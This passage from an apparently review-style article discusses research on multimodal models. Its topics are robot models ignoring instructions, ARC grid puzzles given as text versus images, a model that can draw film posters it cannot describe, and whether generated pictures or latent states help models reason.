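On the Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT nearly always completed the task it had learned to associate with the scene, even though the instruction named another object in view. When the original instruction was replaced with gibberish, it still succeeded 97 to 100% of the time. The Goal and Object results came from separately trained versions, but a single version trained on all the groups behaved the same way (98% and 0%).

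π0.5 did not ignore the instruction. On the Object tasks it completed the scene's usual task 30% of the time and neither task 42% of the time, so the conflict often made it fail altogether. With gibberish or no instruction, its success fell to between 62 and 72%. Other studies that Xie and Alanwar review also disagree about how much instructions matter. In one, corrupted instructions left the robots' movements unchanged, while in another, rewording the instruction lowered success by 22 to 52 percentage points.

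These results are a serious problem for the idea that models rely on words wherever they can. The instruction was short, clear and in English, and the same type of model followed it almost perfectly when the task required it.

### Cues that were redundant in training

Xie and Alanwar suggest that a model learns to use whichever source best predicts the right output in its training data, and may ignore a source that adds nothing. Questions often predict their answers without the picture, and transcripts often match the speaker's mood. In the Object tasks, the scene predicts the instruction. The same tendency could therefore lead models to neglect pictures, voices or words, depending on the data.

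Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, state the idea mathematically for pictures. Models train by minimising a loss that is low when they give the right answer a high probability. The best model that ignores the picture has a higher average loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once the picture is also known. Suppose 95% of the bananas in the training pictures are yellow and 5% are green. A model that ignores the pictures loses only 0.29 bits of information per question, because "yellow" is usually right. If cups are equally likely to have any of four colours, it loses 2 bits. Training therefore pushes a model much less strongly to use the picture for questions about bananas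 than for questions about cups.

Ahmed and colleagues trained models on questions with blank or wrong images and taught them to say that the image did not support an answer. The rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Teaching general refusals did not have this effect. However, the models sometimes declined to answer questions about valid images, from 3.5 to 25% of the time across four training runs of one model. Training can therefore largely remove the problem, but the result is weaker evidence that redundancy caused it, because the models practised the behaviour that the test measured.

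Xie and Alanwar tried to test the cause directly. They trained OpenVLA on the Goal tasks with a coloured square in the corner of every image, using a different colour for each task, so the model could identify the task without the instruction. If predictability alone decided what a model uses, the robot should have relied less on the instruction. But when the square and the instruction disagreed, it completed the instructed task 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a version trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the square's task only 7 to 8% of the time, barely more than the version trained without squares (3 to 6%).

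The researchers conclude that the model never learned to use the square because it could already follow instructions and had little left to gain. They compare this head start to the Stroop effect, in which people read a word faster than they name its colour because reading is more practised. The result fits part of the hypothesis, since the model did not use the redundant square, but it contradicts the simpler prediction that making the instruction redundant would weaken its effect.

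The square might also have been too hard to learn. It took up a small part of one camera's view, and training changed only a limited set of added weights. An obvious control is to train another copy with the same squares but unreadable instructions. If that copy learned the colours, the head start would be the better explanation. If it didn't, the experiment would provide little evidence about redundancy.

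### Whether models prefer words in general

Some vision-language models give text too much weight, others give it too little, and a robot model can ignore a clear sentence completely, so these results do not fit a general preference for words. A model's answer seems to depend more on which source it learned to rely on, and on how clear each source is, than on whether a source is verbal. Speech models come closest to consistently preferring words, although some of their errors occur because they process the audio poorly.

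The conflicts also test which input a model follows without testing how it represents that input. A model that answers "purple" has followed the picture, but it could have turned the banana's colour into a word early on and weighed that word against "yellow". A robot that follows the scene could likewise be using a list of the objects on the table.

Researchers have mostly not yet compared the models with people. They could easily run the ruler experiment with human participants, using the same blurred markers and sentences and calculating the ideal weights from each person's own errors. If people also copied the midpoint on half the trials, the models' copying would be weak evidence that they are more verbal than people.

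## The same content given as text and as an image

A picture and a text can also carry the same information, so if a model solves a puzzle from the text but not from the picture, the form of the puzzle must have made the difference. On one well-known kind of grid puzzle, models do far better with text than with images. One model, however, could draw film posters from memory much more accurately than it could describe them.

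### Grid puzzles as digits and as pictures

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC, an easier collection from 2023, has 480 puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". The text version gives the colour of every square as a digit from 0 to 9, so it loses no detail. For example, a row with two green squares in the middle might be written as 0 3 3 0.

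In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) gave GPT-4 the puzzles as text and people the same puzzles as images, with up to three guesses per puzzle. GPT-4 solved 33% and people solved 91%. On 48 especially simple puzzles, GPT-4 solved 69% as text, while GPT-4V, which accepts images, solved 23 to 25% as images and people solved 95%. GPT-4V could not reliably write out the grids in the images, so Mitchell and colleagues let it describe its answers in words.

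In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave all 480 puzzles to three newer models, which other models have since replaced, and counted only the first answer. This partly explains why people scored lower than in 2023.

| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% |
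| People | not tested | 73.0% |

Claude's text score would rise to 72.5% if grids in the wrong format counted. When the models could write and run Python code, o3's score on images rose to 29.2%, but the other two models' scores stayed below 7%.

According to Beger and colleagues, nearly all published ARC scores come from grids coded as digits. A high score on ARC or its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, is therefore usually evidence of how well a model handles text, not images.

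The text results may depend on the use of digits and not hold for text in general. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". GPT-5.2's average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They suggest that training on these puzzles has made the model too dependent on the usual digit encoding. The symbols might also split into tokens less regularly than digits do, which would make the grids harder to read.

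### The rules behind the answers

Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule they had found, and compared it with the rule the puzzle's designers intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size and then by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits the examples but gives the wrong answer for the new grid.

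In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to list the least frequent numbers and take the second smallest. This rule happened to give the right answer, so you couldn't tell from accuracy alone that it differed from the intended one.

The next table covers only right answers, from models that received text and could use Python, and from people who saw images.

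| | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| People | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

The human figures exclude the 19% of correct answers for which the team could not classify a rule. Classifying the rules also took some judgment, though four annotators who independently classified the same 192 rules agreed 85% of the time.

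Many of the unintended rules relied on the digits that stood for colours in the text version. People saw the colours themselves, which can't be sorted by size, so they may have avoided such rules only because they never saw the digits. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use the same shortcuts if given digits, but nobody has tested this. With images, o3's right answers rested on unintended rules almost as often as with text (19.3%). However, o3 could use code to convert the image into numbers and had to give its answer as digits, so using images didn't remove digits from the task.

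Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, looked for unreliable rules in another way, using 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle. They gave all the language models the puzzles as text, so the study doesn't compare text with images, and they tested no people. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. Some of these failures may be slips, since a solver who has the right rule but a 10% chance of making a mistake on each grid would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

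Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's internal states after it had read the examples. In 73% of comparisons, where chance is 50%, two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar states than two that required different operations. For puzzles that shared a concept, the figure was 64.5%. Matching the puzzles for visual features such as grid size and colours lowered the figure for operations by less than two percentage points.

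A system can evidently learn this grouping without any language, even though words like "recolour" name the operations. VARC, a small network that processes grids as image patches and was trained only on these puzzles, grouped them by operation even more strongly (86%).

### Misread images or a preference for words

A model may fail on images because it misreads the grid, or because it reads it correctly but reasons less well from images than from symbols. Beger and colleagues found signs of misreading in about half of o3's answers to image puzzles, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. The models got the grid's size wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours.

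The rules the models stated help show where their answers went wrong. The percentages below cover all 480 puzzles, with Python available. The percentages for intended rules in the text version were calculated from the published breakdown.

| | Right answer, text | Right answer, image | Intended rule, text | Intended rule, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 57.3% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 57.5% | 14.4% |
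| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 46.0% | 23.5% |

o3's accuracy fell 46 points when the puzzles changed from text to images, but its rate of finding the intended rule fell only 17 points. Gemini showed a similar pattern, so both models often found the rule but produced the wrong grid. Claude usually failed to find the rule.

The size of the answer also seems to matter. In counting puzzles, where the answer is often just a short row of squares, o3 solved 53% from images and people solved 61%. In puzzles about cleaning up stray squares, where the solver has to reproduce most of the grid, o3 solved 23% from images and people solved 89%. Even with text, o3 solved only 47% of the cleanup puzzles.

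In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) separated finding a rule from applying it on ARC puzzles. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 45.5% of the puzzles when it found the rule from images and applied it to text, 42.5% when it did both with text, and only 25.0% when it did both with images. GPT-4o followed the same pattern, solving 13.5%, 10.5% and 6.25% respectively.

The three-point advantage of images is small and may not be reliable. It also seems to contradict the results of Beger and colleagues, whose models found the intended rule less often from images. But in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the model was given the examples again as text when it applied the rule, so it could correct a rule that was slightly wrong. The 20-point loss from applying the same rule to images is much clearer. It suggests that the models detect the overall pattern but can't place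 every square exactly.

The image condition also required an extra step, because the models always had to answer in digits and so had to translate the colours into numbers. With text, they could use digits throughout. People saw colours and answered with colours. A fair human counterpart would have people type digits in both conditions, after reading digits in one and looking at colours in the other.

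A simple control would be to have the model transcribe each image into digits first, and then to compare its performance on text and images only for the puzzles it transcribed perfectly. This would show whether the gap comes from misreading the squares or from failing to use squares the model has read correctly. The available results are better evidence of misreading, which GPT-4's errors in copying visible seven-by-seven boards also suggest.

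Success with digits isn't good evidence of a verbal representation, because digits record every square without describing the pattern, as they did when GPT-4 typed out its boards.

### Posters that a model can draw but not describe

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can describe in words what it can draw. They asked GPT-5, through ChatGPT, to draw the posters of nine well-known films from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. Another model compared the results with the real posters and wrote a checklist for each, which the researchers corrected by hand. The drawings failed about 6% of the checklist items and the descriptions about 45%.

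GPT-5 drew the poster for the second Harry Potter film almost perfectly. But its written description gave Harry a wand instead of a sword and included Dumbledore, Snape and Malfoy, who are not on the poster. About three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details, even though the prompt asked for accuracy and told the model not to mention anything that wasn't on the poster.

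The checklist somewhat exaggerates the difference because it includes characters and objects that should not appear, which the researchers took from mistakes already found in the drawings and descriptions. In one of the three gradings, the descriptions failed 20 of these 21 items and the drawings failed none. Without these items, the difference is still large, with error rates of 35% for descriptions and 5% for drawings. The drawings also benefited because the researchers chose the most accurate one when ChatGPT offered several.

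Other image-generating models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok 4, couldn't reproduce the posters at all, so the result applies to only one system. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's design, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT passes the title to a separate image generator. If it does, the generator may encode the poster's appearance even though the language model doesn't, and the two results would come from different networks.

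### Invented faces and made-up words

To rule this out, Aerni and colleagues trained two open models that generate both text and images, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They updated only the language model inside each one, so whatever the models learned had to be in the part that also answers questions.

In the first experiment, the models learned to draw 600 invented people from their names. The portraits covered every combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five options for accessories. Given only a name, the models usually drew the right features. When they had to choose the same features from a list, they were about a third as accurate and barely better than chance (around 20%).

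In the second experiment, Aerni and colleagues made up a word for each of six colours, five background patterns, four positions and seven shapes. A triangle, for instance, was a "leamasifer". They trained the models to draw pictures from four of these words at a time and held back a fifth of the 840 combinations for testing. The models drew the new combinations accurately too, so they had learned how each word affected the picture rather than just memorising whole pictures. However, when asked what a word meant, they did little better than guessing. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures but chose the right position from a list of four less than 25% of the time.

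Harmon handles text poorly in general, which could explain some of its failures. However, when it received a German description of a face and answered the same kind of question, its accuracy was low but clearly above chance. A general weakness with questions therefore doesn't fully explain why it failed to describe the faces it had learned.

These experiments are good evidence of visual knowledge that a model can't put into words. The prompt contained only a name or a made-up word, so the right hair colour or position could only have come from what the model had learned. The features have ordinary names, unlike the squiggles and bicycle joints that models matched poorly. The models could use the words "red" and "triangle", but they couldn't connect "leamasifer" with "triangle" without drawing one.

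The failure may be due to the direction of training rather than a general separation between pictures and words. The models were trained to go from a made-up word to a picture, but never to an ordinary word. Aerni and colleagues compare this to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A".

Researchers could test this by teaching a model the ordinary meanings of half the made-up words and then asking about the other half. If it answered correctly, it already had the knowledge and only needed practice in expressing it. A probe could also check whether the model's internal state for "leamasifer" resembles its state for "triangle" before the model draws anything.

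The study had no human participants, but people have similar gaps. Patients with optic aphasia can recognise an object by sight but can't name it, and a healthy person may recognise a poster at once but describe it badly. Since few people could draw the posters, a fairer human test would have them pick the real poster from altered copies and then describe it.

Aerni and colleagues also warn that safeguards which cover only a model's text may miss what it can produce as images.

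The poster and puzzle results may both reflect the form in which the material appeared in the models' training data. Aerni and colleagues point out that websites are more likely to show a film's title with its poster than with a detailed description of the poster. ARC puzzles, by contrast, are mostly given to language models as digits.

### Drawing as a step in reasoning

If a model can draw something it can't describe, it might answer better by drawing first and then looking at the result. Aerni and colleagues asked GPT-5 to "visualize" each poster before describing it, which did not help. However, GPT-5 could not generate an image while reasoning, so the experiment did not test whether drawing first would help.

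Yu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Can Image Generation Help Visual Reasoning?*, tested whether generated pictures help models answer questions about images. A vision-language model read a question about an image and wrote a short description of another picture meant to help. An image generator drew that picture, and the model answered with both pictures available. Across 13 pairs of models and generators and ten tasks, adding the picture lowered accuracy by an average of 3.7 points, and accuracy fell in 106 of the 130 results. The largest losses, 21 points on average, came in searches for small objects in detailed photographs.

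For three of the tasks, Yu and colleagues compared this method with written reasoning, using Qwen3-VL-8B.

| | Charts | Maths with figures | Scenes for robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 40.8% | 61.2% | 44.3% |
| With a generated picture | 38.7% | 57.3% | 42.8% |
| With written reasoning | 56.6% | 63.7% | 36.7% |
| With both | 51.2% | 60.8% | 28.8% |

Written reasoning raised accuracy considerably on charts and slightly on maths, but lowered it on the robot scenes, as it had for some models matching unfamiliar shapes. Adding a generated picture lowered accuracy in all three tasks, with or without written reasoning. In a separate run on the robot scenes, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 45.5% over ten successive edits of the picture, but it went up and down between rounds, so the gain may be due to chance.

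One task, judging whether an object would fit in a certain place, seemed to benefit clearly. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 13 pairs, by up to 23.8 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that a drawing of the object in position helps because it shows exactly what the model has to judge. But when they kept the written hint the same and changed only the picture, the generated picture added just 1.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, which could easily be chance, so much of the improvement may have come from planning in words.

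Models that both draw and answer had mixed results. BAGEL gained 25.7 points on the same task and 8.1 on maths with figures, while Janus-Pro lost more than nine points on each. Both models lost accuracy on eight of the ten tasks.

In a small sample of failures, 66% began with a hint that requested the wrong picture, 28% involved a faulty drawing and 6% a mistake in the final answer. In the photograph searches, the drawing was often the problem. On 43 questions where the hint asked for a close-up, accuracy was 72% when the researchers cropped the original photograph and 51% when the generator drew the close-up. A generator fills in plausible-looking details, which can replace the small object that the question is about.

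Better pictures would probably help only a little. When Yu and colleagues supplied correct helper pictures, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 49.8% on mazes and by about two points on two other tasks. So poor picture generation can't be the whole problem, since a model also has to use the picture well. People often draw diagrams to solve problems, but the study doesn't measure how much sketching would help them on the same questions.

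### Reasoning without words or pictures

Some researchers have tried to let models reason without producing text or images. In latent reasoning, the model uses its final internal state as the next input for several steps, so it doesn't have to choose a word at each one. In principle, these states could keep visual detail that a word would lose. In latent visual reasoning, training usually pushes the states to resemble the model's representation of a helpful picture, such as a close-up.

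Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, found little sign that the models use their latent states this way. In three models, the latent states were very similar even for completely different questions, and they became more alike with each step. The researchers then replaced every latent state in one of the models, Monet, with the same fixed list of numbers. Accuracy changed by no more than one point on three benchmarks and rose slightly on one. When Monet received only its latent states and not the image, it did worse on 30 questions about the image than a model guessing from the text.

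Li and colleagues also compared Monet directly with written reasoning. They replaced the helpful pictures in Monet's training examples with written descriptions of what the pictures showed. A model trained on the descriptions beat Monet by 4.0 and 4.9 points on two benchmarks of detailed images. Both models learned from the same source data, so this is fairly good evidence that words worked better than latent states, at least with this training method.

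*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports the same weakness in four models, including Monet. For each model, at least one uninformative replacement for the latent states left accuracy roughly unchanged. Training with latent states might still improve a model in other ways, but these models don't seem to need the states themselves to answer.

In *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), latent reasoning raised BAGEL's score from 7.5 to 11.7 on MIRA, a test that requires several visual steps. BAGEL with latent reasoning also did better than Uni-CoT, a related model that reasons through discrete tokens. The study attributes the gain to latent states keeping visual detail that a fixed vocabulary would lose. Given the results for Monet, a higher score isn't enough to establish this. Replacing the latent states would test it more directly.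 *Oddin* (2026) describes a similar design, which replaces intermediate pictures with latent states to avoid drawing every pixel.

A state that isn't a word can still carry verbal content. *Render-of-Thought* (2026) turned written reasoning into images of text and trained a model to reason with latent states based on those images, so the states encoded written reasoning in a visual form. The model needed a quarter to a third as many tokens as with written reasoning, and its accuracy on maths and logic was competitive.
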